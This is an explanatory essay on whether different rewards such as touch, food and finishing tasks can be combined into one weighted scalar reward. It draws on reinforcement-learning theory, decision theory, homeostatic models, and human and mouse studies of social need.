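# Can touch, food and finishing a task be modelled as one reward with weighted parts?

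## The question and the terms it needs

People and other animals pursue very different goods, such as food, rest, company and safety. Because their time and strength are limited, they regularly give up some of one good to get more of another. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists often describe these choices with a single quantity, called utility, reward or value depending on the field, and treat the creature as if it picked whatever offered the most of it. It is unclear whether this convenient description fits a creature that wants hugs, food and finished work, and whose wish for one of these does not fade when it has plenty of another.

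In 2022, a participant on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, raised this question in one of the forum's *AI Questions Open Threads*, which take any question about AI, however basic. The participant was trying to picture AI safety as a game design problem and got stuck on the idea that rewards come in types. The participant wrote that hugs, good food and finishing a task each give a different type of reward, since a person can have enough of one and will then look for the others. The participant also guessed that the body uses different chemistry for each, with oxytocin for touch, dopamine for finished tasks and something to do with sugar for food. AI developers seemed able to vary only the amount of reward, so the participant asked what the equivalent of a different type would be in AI.

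Another participant answered that separate machinery in the body need not matter to the mathematics, and wrote the rewards as a sum:

reward = S(hugs) + S(food) + S(finishing tasks) + S(free time) - S(pain) ...

The same comment noted that people who cook give up time and risk cutting a finger because they want a better meal and closer ties with others. Yet "no one would want to get cancer to obtain more hugs", and presumably not even to go from no hugs to one. The commenter concluded that human rewards are not "completely independent magisteria", that is, domains with no authority over one another, and that some biological mechanism must integrate expected rewards and pains into decisions. The commenter had proposed the sum, and meant the cancer example as an objection to treating the rewards as independent, not to the sum itself.

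The questioner accepted that a weighted sum could encode the different rewards in one signal, but asked whether the different feelings do anything in behaviour that the sum leaves out. In a competing model from the thread, each reward works like a thermostat, and the creature trades off the settings against one another.

### Reward, value and utility

In everyday speech, a reward is a bonus for doing unusually well, such as chocolate for good school marks, as the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz notes in *Reward* (2015). Researchers use the word more widely, to include a plain lunch as well as a prize. In a longer review, Schultz (2015) argues that something is a reward because of the behaviour it induces, not its physical make-up. Sugar and a hug have no chemistry in common, but both are rewards if people come back for them.

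"Reward" could therefore mean either the soup or its effect on the person who eats it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions work best, the word refers only to the effect, the immediate signal of how good or bad an outcome is for the creature or system that receives it. The soup itself is a good. The first warm spoonful brings a positive reward, and a burnt tongue brings a negative one.

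Value looks further ahead. It is the total reward, now and later, that a creature can expect from an option. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, and theorists express this with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

value = expected total of (reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + ...)

Suppose chopping vegetables has a reward of -1 and the dinner that follows has a reward of 4, while a bag of crisps has an immediate reward of 2 and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, cooking has a value of -1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 and the crisps have a value of 2. Someone who chooses by value will cook, even though the crisps have the higher immediate reward.

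Utility is a number assigned to options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If Anna prefers soup to bread and bread to crisps, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order counts. But the choice of numbers matters once utilities are added. If company at the table adds 1.5, bread with company (3.5) beats soup alone on the first set of numbers (3) but loses to it on the second (100). Adding rewards therefore requires more than a ranking. The size of the gaps between the numbers must also matter, and a gap of a given size must represent the same difference in value for company as for food.

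Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It states that everything "we mean by goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number an agent receives, called its reward. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* (Taha, 2023) dates the hypothesis to 2004 and reports a discussion of it between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas. The hypothesis covers every goal, including goals that involve hugs, but doesn't specify where the number comes from.

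It also does not equate reward with pleasure. Taha writes that pleasure and pain often coincide with reward but don't always, as when an athlete endures painful training for the sake of a later achievement. This example is weak because the pain may be a negative reward now that larger rewards outweigh later. In that case, the athlete illustrates the difference between reward and value. A clearer example would be a signal that shapes what someone learns to choose without feeling good or bad. Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

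The programmer of a game-playing program writes its reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into rewards. Living creatures have to generate rewards themselves from what they perceive. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin therefore describes a human reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. It assigns positive values to food, sex and some social interactions, and negative values to injury and illness. It does not include ice cream, books or particular friendships, which people must learn to value. On this account, food is a reward in the strict sense and a hug plausibly is. Finishing a task is harder to place. Butlin cites psychologists who hold that people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals, and theorists who explain part of this motivation by treating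 progress in learning as itself rewarding.

### One number or several

A scalar reward is a single number, while a vector reward has a separate number for each kind of good. For example, a hotel's overall star rating is a scalar. Its scores for cleanliness, quiet and breakfast form a vector, so a guest can see that the hotel is clean but noisy.

Sutton's hypothesis concerns scalars, and so does a well-known later argument by David Silver and colleagues that the pursuit of reward is enough to produce intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, which disputes that argument, notes that they describe reward as "a special scalar observation". Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning start from vectors. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert give the example of an agent that aims to make money and avoid harming its environment. It can score each action on both objectives, and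 much of the research in the field concerns how to combine such a list of values into one number. Ordinary AI training often does something similar. One reply on the LessWrong thread described an image generator whose training signal reflects that a picture has too much blue in it, looks too little like a cat and fails to fool a second network that tries to spot artificial images. The training procedure then makes a single adjustment meant to improve all three.

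Hugs are counted, while food is measured in calories and tasks perhaps in hours. If someone added the raw figures, 2,000 calories would far outweigh three hugs only because of the units chosen. Normalisation rescales different quantities to a shared range so that they can be added. A teacher does this when she converts a mark out of 20 and a mark out of 100 to percentages before averaging them.

A weight is the factor that sets how much one kind of reward counts in the sum. The same teacher may count the final examination twice as much as the essay. Normalising the marks does not determine these weights, since the examination and the essay can both be marked from 0 to 100 and still differ in importance.

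Saturation means that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and the total levels off at a ceiling. The first slice of bread matters a great deal to a hungry person and the sixth hardly at all. The questioner's observation about having enough of one thing describes saturation.

The formula on the thread contains no explicit weights and does not define S. Its author spoke of "normalized criteria" and the questioner of "weighted factors", so a fuller version of what they seem to have had in mind would be:

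reward = w₁S₁(hugs) + w₂S₂(food) + w₃S₃(finished tasks) + w₄S₄(free time) - w₅S₅(pain)

Each S normalises one good and lets it saturate, and each w is a weight. The model is additive, meaning that each good contributes its own term and no term depends on the others. In this form, the model can't represent a hug being worth more to a child who has just grazed her knee, because the term for hugs would then depend on pain.

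The formula's author also described the animal as seeking a Pareto optimum among its criteria, a state in which no criterion can improve unless another gets worse. This is a looser condition than maximizing the sum. A day with many hugs and little work and a day with few hugs and a lot of work may both be Pareto optima, so choosing between them requires the weights or some other rule.

### Three claims in the phrase "one reward"

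Saying that touch, food and finishing a task all come down to one reward could mean any of three things. The choice claim is that a person chooses as if they were maximising one number. The brain claim is that the brain actually computes such a number and uses it to decide. The feeling claim is that all rewards share one felt quality and differ only in how much of it they contain. The questioner on the thread was asking about the feeling claim when they asked whether rewards are "essentially all the same pain/pleasure axis attached to different items".

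The philosopher David Spurrett (2014) found a similar confusion in the sciences of behaviour, where authors repeatedly assert that there must be a "common currency" for the values of different options. He compares two much-cited statements that sound alike but concern different things. The ecologists McNamara and Houston wrote in 1986 that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage needs a common currency for comparing costs and benefits. In effect, they were measuring offspring. Ten years later Shizgal and Conover wrote that orderly choice requires the utility of all competing resources to lie "on a single, common dimension". They were inferring something about how rats make decisions from experiments in which the animals chose between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain, and valued a combination of the two at approximately the sum of its parts.

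Spurrett mainly distinguishes an ultimate currency, which describes a pattern in choices, from a proximal currency, which plays a part in the process that produces them. The choice claim is about an ultimate currency, and the brain claim is about a proximal one. He then divides ultimate currencies into evolutionary ones, which measure contribution to fitness, and subjective ones, which are whatever the individual's own choices reveal. The two can easily differ. People choose sex with contraceptives, and laboratory animals work for sweeteners that do not nourish them. One of the LessWrong replies made much the same distinction by comparing evolution to a training process. In that comparison, genetic fitness is the standard by which evolution shaped human beings, while pleasure and pain are signals that people can feel and respond to. Hugs, food and finished tasks, as the questioner meant them,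 fall under subjective currencies.

Even the choice claim depends on how consistent choices must be. The same person's choices at a buffet can meet the standard behavioural psychologists use but not the one economists use. Economists tend to require that preferences never run in a circle, because a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap until they had nothing left, which economists call a money pump. Behavioural psychologists accept that people and animals may switch to a smaller reward because it has come close in time, as long as some formula predicts the switch.

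Consistent choices do not establish the brain claim, as Spurrett shows with the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*. It eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. Laying releases a hormone that inhibits movement of the mouth. An observer could describe the result as a sensible balance between food and offspring, even though nothing in the slug represents the worth of a meal or an egg. The hormone is still an integrating mechanism, meaning any process that lets different kinds of reward and harm affect the same decision. The commenter who wrote about cancer and hugs asked only for a mechanism of this kind.

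Spurrett reports three arguments for a proximal currency: it best explains the order in behaviour; competing motives must pass through a bottleneck, the "final common path", before they reach the muscles; and researchers can observe the currency in the brain. All three are in dispute. Butlin also questions whether anyone has a single reward function, since many researchers think that people learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions.

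The brain claim also has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, different rewards share a common scale, meaning that their signals have the same range of strength but remain distinguishable by kind. In the stronger form, the brain converts rewards into a common currency in a narrower sense than Spurrett's, a single quantity that no longer shows what kind of reward it came from. A shop's total takings, similarly, don't show whether customers bought bread or books. Both forms allow the brain to compare rewards.

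The feeling claim takes pleasure and pain as the common scale, as Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians did and, Spurrett notes, some pain researchers still do. It does not follow from either of the other claims. A conventional chess program, one of Spurrett's examples of a proximal currency, scores each position and plays towards the best one, but hardly anyone thinks it enjoys winning. Butlin leaves open whether pleasure is reward, a signal of reward or only one kind of reward. The questioner on LessWrong could therefore accept all the mathematics and still ask what purpose the difference between a hug and a meal serves.

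## The view that a weighted sum is enough

On this view, one number can describe what a person chooses, even though a hug, a meal and a finished task depend on different mechanisms. Someone who gives up an hour with friends to cook a better dinner shows that they value the better dinner more, and a weight can represent that preference.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that, for agents in general, a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They define the agent as only the part that makes decisions. Everything else, including its own body, belongs to the environment, which sends it observations and a reward. Differences in hormones and blood sugar therefore lie outside the agent and are irrelevant to the claim. AI developers already combine rewards in this way. A 2025 survey, *Reward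 Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a common approach that takes a weighted sum of the task reward and an internal reward for things like exploring.

Silver and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or -1 for a loss. It still learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence, trade-offs that earlier researchers had struggled to formalise. But territory in Go matters only as a means to winning, so its value depends on how much it helps a player win. People don't usually want hugs and dinner as means to some further result that both serve, so the weights in a human sum must come from somewhere else.

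Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, has put the view more bluntly. His critics report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that when they gave a talk on learning with several objectives in 2015, he responded that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Silver and colleagues also say that, in principle, a designer can encode any behaviour by choosing a reward that the behaviour maximises. They cite the economist Gérard Debreu, who showed in 1954 the conditions under which numbers can represent a ranking. Because a reward can be chosen to fit any behaviour, the view is hard to refute, but it also rules out little. Debreu's result provides a number for each whole option, such as an evening with soup and two hugs. It doesn't follow that the number splits into a term for soup and a term for hugs, as the LessWrong formula assumes.

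### Satiety without a second signal

One simple curve that could serve as S in the formula is:

S(x) = 1 - e^(-x)

Here x is the amount of a good and e is about 2.718. S starts at 0 and rises towards a limit of 1. The first hug adds 0.63 to S, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09.

Suppose someone has four hours to divide between hugs and food, and x now counts hours. Hugs have a weight of 1 and food has a weight of 2. With h hours of hugs and f hours of food:

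total reward = S(h) + 2 × S(f), where h + f = 4

The total is highest when the last minute of hugs adds as much as the last minute of food. If it added less, moving that minute to food would raise the total. The slope of S at x is e^(-x), so the best split satisfies e^(-h) = 2e^(-f), which means f exceeds h by ln 2, or about 0.69 hours. About 1.65 hours of hugs and 2.35 hours of food give a total of 2.62. Four hours of food alone would give only 1.96, even though food has twice the weight.

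The same sum also produces switching. If the person decides one hour at a time and takes whichever good adds more, the afternoon goes as follows:

| Hour | Next hour of food adds | Next hour of hugs adds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.63 | food |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.63 | hugs |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.23 | food |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.23 | hugs |

Satiety and switching do not require a second reward signal, because each choice compares two amounts of a single quantity. This behaviour made the questioner on LessWrong suspect different types of reward.

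The person mixes food and hugs because the reward from each saturates. If every hour of food added 2 and every hour of hugs added 1, without limit, the person would eat for all four hours. Saturation also makes the weights matter less. Doubling the weight on food from 2 to 4 moves only about 21 minutes from hugs to food, and the person stops hugging altogether only when food has about 55 times the weight of hugs.

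The person needs a separate record of how much of each good they have already had, but modellers can treat this record as part of the situation rather than part of the reward. Gershman (2025) notes in *Subjective functions* that even hunger can count as part of the environment if the theorist draws the agent's boundary narrowly enough. A more serious gap is that S never recovers. Last week's dinner reduces the reward of today's as much as a dinner an hour ago would, so a realistic model must let the reward of food rise again as the person's need for it returns.

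### When rewards can be added

In the 1960s, economists and psychologists worked out which preferences a sum can represent. Debreu showed in 1960 that an additive model is possible for three or more goods if preferences between amounts of any two goods do not depend on the levels of the others, and if the preferences are consistent and have no sudden jumps. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call the first condition preferential independence in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a handbook for people who make such choices in practice.

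A meal that is worth more in company breaks the condition. Suppose Anna cares about her meal, her free time and company. When she is alone, she would rather have a sandwich and a long evening than a restaurant dinner and a short evening. When friends are with her, she prefers the dinner. In an additive model, her choice when alone requires:

S(sandwich) + S(long evening) > S(dinner) + S(short evening)

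Company adds the same amount to both sides, so it can't reverse the inequality. No set of weights and curves will fit both of Anna's choices.

A defender of the single number can reply by adding an interaction term, which multiplies the values of two goods. Suppose the sandwich counts for 0.4, the dinner 0.9, the long evening 0.9, the short evening 0.3 and company 1, and the added term is 0.5 × company × meal. When Anna is alone, the sandwich with the long evening scores 1.3 and the dinner with the short evening scores 1.2. With friends, the dinner option scores higher, at 2.65 to 2.5. Keeney and Raiffa use formulas of this kind themselves.

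The model still ranks Anna's evenings by a single number, but that number is no longer a simple sum, because the reward of a meal now depends on who is at the table. The more often a modeller makes this repair, the less the model predicts. Five goods have 26 possible combinations of two or more, and a model with a free weight for each could fit almost any pattern of choices.

Finishing a task may also interact with other goods. *Responses to Success* (Schall, Goetz and colleagues, 2015) proposed that people forgo pleasant experiences while a task is incomplete, even when it is going well. One study asked 100 people how much they would want a pleasant experience in an imagined situation, and another measured the behaviour of 115 people in a real one. Both supported the prediction. People may postpone the pleasant experience because a break can delay the reward for finishing or put it at risk,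 and a weighted sum can represent that effect on later rewards. The results could also mean that the reward of the experience itself depends on whether the work is done, which would break the additive model.

A weighted sum must meet a stricter condition when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides Anna's day. One gamble gives her both a hug and a dinner, or neither. The other gives her exactly one of the two. Both gambles offer a 50 per cent chance of each, so they have the same expected reward under an additive model. If Anna dreads a day with neither and prefers the second gamble, the model fails, even if a sum fits all her choices without risk. Keeney and Raiffa call the stricter condition additive independence. Applying a nonlinear function to the total would solve the problem, but the reward would again no longer be a simple sum.

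With only two goods, there is no third good to vary, so the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey used a different test in 1964. Suppose Anna likes two hugs and a snack at least as much as one hug and a lunch, and likes one hug and a dinner at least as much as three hugs and a snack. If a weighted sum describes her preferences, she must also like two hugs and a dinner at least as much as three hugs and a lunch, because the single hug and the snack cancel out when the two comparisons are added.

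If Anna's choices pass the test and meet some technical conditions, they determine the numbers in the sum, apart from a zero point for each good and one shared unit. They show, for example, whether going from no hug to one hug adds more to the sum than going from a snack to a lunch. Adding rewards requires this comparison, and we can get it from her trade-offs without measuring her pleasure. Her choices don't determine how to divide each term into a weight and a curve, since a weight of 2 on a curve with a ceiling of 1 gives the same term as a weight of 1 on the same curve doubled to a ceiling of 2. The modeller has to decide that, and some ways of dividing the terms cause trouble.

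### Normalising by the options on offer

One method is to score each good from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best. Suppose Anna gives hugs and food a weight of 1 each and can spend the evening with friends, at a restaurant or at home with an empty fridge. Then a cousin invites her to a family reunion, where she would get 20 hugs but the food would be inedible.

| Evening | Hugs | Food (0 to 10) | Score before the invitation | Score after the invitation |
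|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 6 | 4 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| Restaurant | 2 | 9 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reunion | 20 | 0 | not on offer | 1.00 |

Anna was going to see her friends. After being invited to a reunion, she goes to the restaurant instead, although she turns the reunion down and nothing about the other evenings has changed. The weights are still 1 on paper, but in effect they depend on which evenings are available. Before the invitation, a hug was worth one sixth of the range of hugs and a point of food one ninth of the range of food, so one hug made up for 1.5 points of food. The reunion stretches the range of hugs to 20, so one hug now makes up for only 0.45 points.

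The additive model avoids this problem as long as its scale stays the same from one menu to the next. A fixed curve such as S measures hugs against the most that hugs could ever add, whatever else is available. Keeney and Raiffa also fix the worst and best level of each good before they ask about weights, so a weight in their method is meaningful only together with those levels.

### Finishing a task as a term in the sum

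People's actual valuations do shift with the menu. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a customer who orders chocolate at an ice cream cart that normally sells only chocolate and vanilla. The customer then discovers that the cart also has pistachio, which they like even more, and the chocolate becomes less satisfying. One explanation is range adaptation, which rescales outcomes much as Anna did:

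adapted reward = (outcome - worst on offer) / (best on offer - worst on offer)

Molinaro and Collins propose a weighted sum instead. The customer wanted the best ice cream available, so the reward combines the taste of the chocolate with a sense of having missed the goal:

reward = ω × goal reached + (1 - ω) × outcome

"Goal reached" is 1 if the person picked the best available option and 0 if not. The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1. In the model, a person estimates the value of each option, moves that estimate part of the way towards each new reward, and tends to choose options with higher estimates.

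The comparison with range adaptation used seven data sets. Three came from published experiments with 935 participants in total. Molinaro and Collins had to simulate choices for the fourth because the original data were not public. The last three were their new experiment with 50 participants, a replication with 55 and a control version with 50.

In the largest published experiment, 800 people learned by trial and error which symbol in each pair gave points more often. In one kind of pair, the worse symbol had a 25 per cent chance of giving 10 points. In another, the better symbol had a 75 per cent chance of giving 1 point. When later offered these two symbols together, people chose the ten-point symbol only 42 per cent of the time, although it gave 2.5 points on average and the other gave 0.75. They seem to have learned which symbol was better in each pair as well as how many points each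 symbol gave.

Both models can reproduce this mistake. The weighted sum best described an estimated 34 per cent of these participants and range adaptation 19 per cent, with simpler or hybrid models covering the rest. In an experiment with 75 people, most of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder, the weighted sum best described 50 per cent and range adaptation 39 per cent. Range adaptation was slightly ahead in the remaining published experiment, which had 60 participants, with 52 per cent against 45 per cent for the weighted sum.

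The new experiment separates the two explanations more clearly. Participants learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. In one set, the 50-point symbol was the best on offer half the times it appeared, because it often appeared with only the 14-point symbol. In the other set, it was never the best. Both sets had the same range, so range adaptation predicts no preference between the two 50-point symbols. But participants chose the one that had often been the best 76 per cent of the time, and they rated it at about 56 points, compared with 39 for the other. The replication and the control version showed the same pattern.

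In their main results, Molinaro and Collins report average estimates of ω for some data sets, all between 0.46 and 0.56. If ω is 0.5 and outcomes are scaled from 0 to 1, a 50-point symbol gives a reward of 0.75 when it is the best on offer and 0.25 when it isn't.

This is good evidence that reaching a goal can add to a reward, but it is weaker evidence about hugs, food and finished tasks. The goal was to pick the symbol with the most points, so both terms came from the same points. Molinaro and Collins also assumed that the terms add, and they set the reward for reaching the goal equal to the largest possible outcome. The experiments therefore could not show how the brain puts a goal on the same scale as an unrelated good. The weight also changed with the set-up, averaging 0.60 in the largest experiment when participants saw how many points the other option would have given and 0.53 when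 they did not. The formula is a sum, but it doesn't give each good a fixed term of its own, because the goal term depends on the other options. The same scoop of chocolate therefore has a different reward on a different menu.

It is also unclear whether people value finishing a task for its own sake. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) distinguishes ends, which have a reward of their own, from means, which matter only because of what they lead to. Someone in a psychology experiment may follow the task instructions only to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter. If the sum already includes those rewards, a separate term for finishing the task would count them twice.

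However, something that starts as a means to a reward can become rewarding in itself. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005) in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to get the cue. Ticking off an item on a list might become rewarding in itself in the same way if praise or rest has often followed it.

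People can also treat an arbitrary outcome as a reward because it is their current goal. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) replaced points with abstract images labelled "goal" or "nongoal". Participants learned from these images, but less well than from points, and they learned less well as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four. In a second experiment, they learned better when a simple rule identified the goal images, such as all of them being purple, than when they had to remember each one. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning. How well a goal works as a reward would then depend on what else the person has to keep in mind, whereas the simple formula uses constant weights.

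The effect of completion may also depend on the reward for the task. *Deriving Mental Energy From Task Completion* reports an experiment in which people could choose to evaluate more books. When the reward was high, people who had completed a task evaluated 5.3 books on average, compared with 3.1 for those who had not. When the reward was low, completion made no clear difference. The evidence for this interaction is weak (p = 0.024), and persistence is only an indirect sign of reward. But if the finding holds up, completion does not add the same bonus to every task.

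A constant bonus for finishing a task would also have absurd results. Gershman points out that if an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching any goal and can choose its own goals, it will keep choosing the nearest achievable one. A person like this would spend the day writing trivial tasks on a list and crossing them out. Making the bonus saturate is a clumsy solution, because the tenth task of the day would then be unrewarding even if it were new and interesting.

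Gershman proposes that agents also seek results that are better than they expected:

score = α × value + (1 - α) × (value - expected value)

Here α (alpha) is a weight between 0 and 1, and the expected value is the agent's current estimate. Suppose a new crossword has a value of 0.9, but the solver expected only 0.2. With α at 0.5, its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. Once the solver knows the puzzle and expects 0.9, the score falls to 0.45, and an unfamiliar crossword becomes more attractive. Gershman cites as support a gambling study in which people's reported well-being closely followed how far recent results had exceeded or fallen short of their expectations. This suggests that people value pleasant surprises, but it doesn't test the formula. The score is still a weighted sum, though one of its terms depends on what the agent has learned.

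Rewarding progress instead of completion creates a similar loophole. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. If the runner earns a bonus for getting faster and loses nothing for getting slower, the best strategy is to improve, slip back and improve again. The paper cites a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues showing that a progress bonus can change the best strategy unless it is the new situation's score minus the old one's. If the runner gains 2 points for cutting a training run from 50 minutes to 48, they must lose 2 points for going back to 50.

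## The view that reward is the reduction of need

In the thermostat model, eating is rewarding because it closes a gap between the body's current state and its setting. The gap reopens as the body uses up energy, which would explain why hunger returns within hours of a meal. The saturation curve in the weighted sum does not explain this.

The best-known early version of this idea is the drive reduction theory that the psychologist Clark Hull developed in the 1940s. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combined the idea with reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a creature learns by trial and error which actions keep these variables within their bounds.

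### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory describes the creature's internal state as a list of numbers, one for each variable that the body regulates, and gives each variable a setpoint. The gap is the difference between the two, and the drive combines all the gaps:

drive = (|gap₁|ⁿ + |gap₂|ⁿ + ...)^(1/m)

reward = drive before - drive after

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive grows and how the gaps affect one another. Suppose energy and water each have a setpoint of 10, n is 4 and m is 2. When only one variable is away from its setpoint, the drive is the square of its gap. If a meal adds 3 units of energy and the person isn't thirsty, the rewards are:

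| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward of the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | -9 |

The same plate of food gives a hungry person a large reward and a nearly full person a small one. For someone already at the setpoint, it is a punishment because it pushes energy too high. A saturating curve such as S can't represent this punishment because it levels off but never falls.

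Now suppose the hungry person is equally thirsty, with energy and water both at 4. The drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9. The meal lowers it to 37.1, so its reward is 13.8, about half what it was without thirst. A drink that adds 3 units of water also has a reward of 13.8. But the meal and the drink together have a reward of 38.2, well above the 27.6 from adding their separate rewards, because drinking reduces the thirst that was lowering the reward of eating.

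This effect depends on the values of n and m. If n were 2 and m were 1, the drive would be a sum of squares, and thirst would not affect the reward of a meal. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 partly because animals' needs seem to compete. They cite findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

### One number with changing weights

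The drive is a single number at every moment, and so is the reward, which is all that Sutton's reward hypothesis requires.

For a very small mouthful, the reward is even close to a weighted sum:

reward ≈ w₁ × food + w₂ × water

Each weight is the rate at which the drive falls as the corresponding gap closes. In the example, the weight on food is 12 when the person is 6 units short of energy and not thirsty, 4 when they are 2 units short, and about 8.5 when they are 6 units short of both energy and water. The weight becomes negative once energy exceeds the setpoint. Weights measured before a meal would therefore be wrong by the end of it.

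Fixed weights are a special case. If n and m are both 1, the drive is simply the sum of the gaps, and each unit of food has the same reward until the person reaches the setpoint. (Keramati and Gutkin call this Euclidean distance, but their formula gives that only when both numbers are 2.)

If reward is the reduction of need, a person can't increase their total reward by getting hungrier before eating, because the increase in hunger counts as negative reward. Suppose someone with a drive of 36 can eat enough to remove it now, or can wait until the drive has risen to 49 and then eat enough to remove it. The later meal has the larger reward, 49 against 36, but waiting has a reward of -13, so both plans add up to 36. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating now still gives 36, but waiting gives only -13 + 0.9 × 49 = 31.1.

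Keramati and Gutkin prove a general version of this. For any creature that discounts later rewards, the plan with the highest total reward is also the plan with the lowest discounted total of drive. The questioner wondered whether seeking reward and keeping to setpoints are "just the same somehow", and under these assumptions they are. The proof does not show that real creatures have a drive of this form, or that hugs and finished tasks belong in it.

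### The reward paradox

A program learning to play a video game receives points directly from the game. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nature provides no such points. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any other, and a creature receives no separate signal of how good they are, so it has to work this out itself. Standard reinforcement learning, however, assumes that the environment supplies the reward. They call this mismatch the reward paradox.

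One possibility is that evolution has built in fixed responses that turn certain sensations into rewards. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger and fatigue but doubt that it explains all rewards. For example, a hamburger is less appealing to someone who is nervous before an exam, and to a committed vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield find moods and moral attitudes harder than hunger to treat as part of the environment.

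Silver and colleagues define the agent so narrowly that even a moral attitude could lie outside it. This keeps the mathematics consistent but doesn't explain why the hamburger has the reward it does. The setpoint view at least offers an explanation, which is that the creature compares its current state with the state it is trying to reach, and reward is its progress toward that state.

### Whether contact is a need

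Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards for which the body has a regulatory system, and they describe social rewards as a challenge for later work. To qualify, contact would have to resemble food in three ways. Going without it should increase the desire for it, having it should reduce that desire, and something in the body should detect the shortfall.

Tomova and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of isolation and fasting in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. Forty healthy adults with active social lives each spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., in a room with food and puzzles but without a phone, email or novels. On another day they went without food for ten hours, and a third day served as a baseline. Each evening they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities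 and flowers.

After isolation, 36 of the 40 people felt lonelier than they had that morning. On average, they rated their craving for company at 66 out of 100, and their craving for food after fasting at 80. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* similarly reports that isolation increased the desire for contact and food deprivation increased the desire for food, but that the effects of food deprivation were almost twice as large.

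The brain scans are less clear. When Tomova and colleagues used anatomy to define a midbrain area rich in dopamine-releasing cells, the area responded more to food after fasting than after isolation, but its response to social pictures did not differ reliably between the two days. Both differences appeared when they looked only at the parts of the midbrain that were most sensitive to reward and novelty in a separate task. Neither response was reliably stronger than on the baseline day. A computer program that had learned to tell from hungry people's brain activity whether they were seeing food or flowers could also tell social pictures from flowers after isolation. However, it was right only 54 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing, and it did about as well on the baseline day. The participants said they wanted company more after isolation, but they never had to work or pay for it,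 so the experiment did not measure what they would have given up for it.

Participants who were lonelier in everyday life reported less craving when they saw the social pictures. A simple thermostat model predicts the opposite, because years of too little company should leave a larger gap between the company people have and their setpoint. Their setpoints may have fallen, or people who respond weakly to company may be more likely to become lonely. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

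Experiments on mice come closer to finding the mechanism that regulates social need. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together, though isolation beyond five days had no further effect. An hour of reunion satisfied the need built up over five days.

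Liu and colleagues then recorded from the hypothalamus, a region that also helps control hunger, thirst and sleep. One group of neurons, the "isolation" neurons, was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet when another mouse arrived. A second group, the "reunion" neurons, did the opposite. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation neurons in mice that lived in groups, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the place where this happened, as if the state was unpleasant. Switching on the reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less contact when they rejoined other mice, and mice preferred the place where these neurons were switched on. This is stronger evidence for a need than the human scans, because the researchers changed the neurons' activity and observed the effect on behaviour.

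Touch mattered most. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider could hear and smell their sisters, yet they sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had lived alone. In another test, 12 isolated mice ran through a short tunnel 30 times. They sought less contact afterwards if the tunnel was lined with soft cloth, but not if it was bare. Brushing against the cloth reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons recorded, although the researchers recorded only 15.

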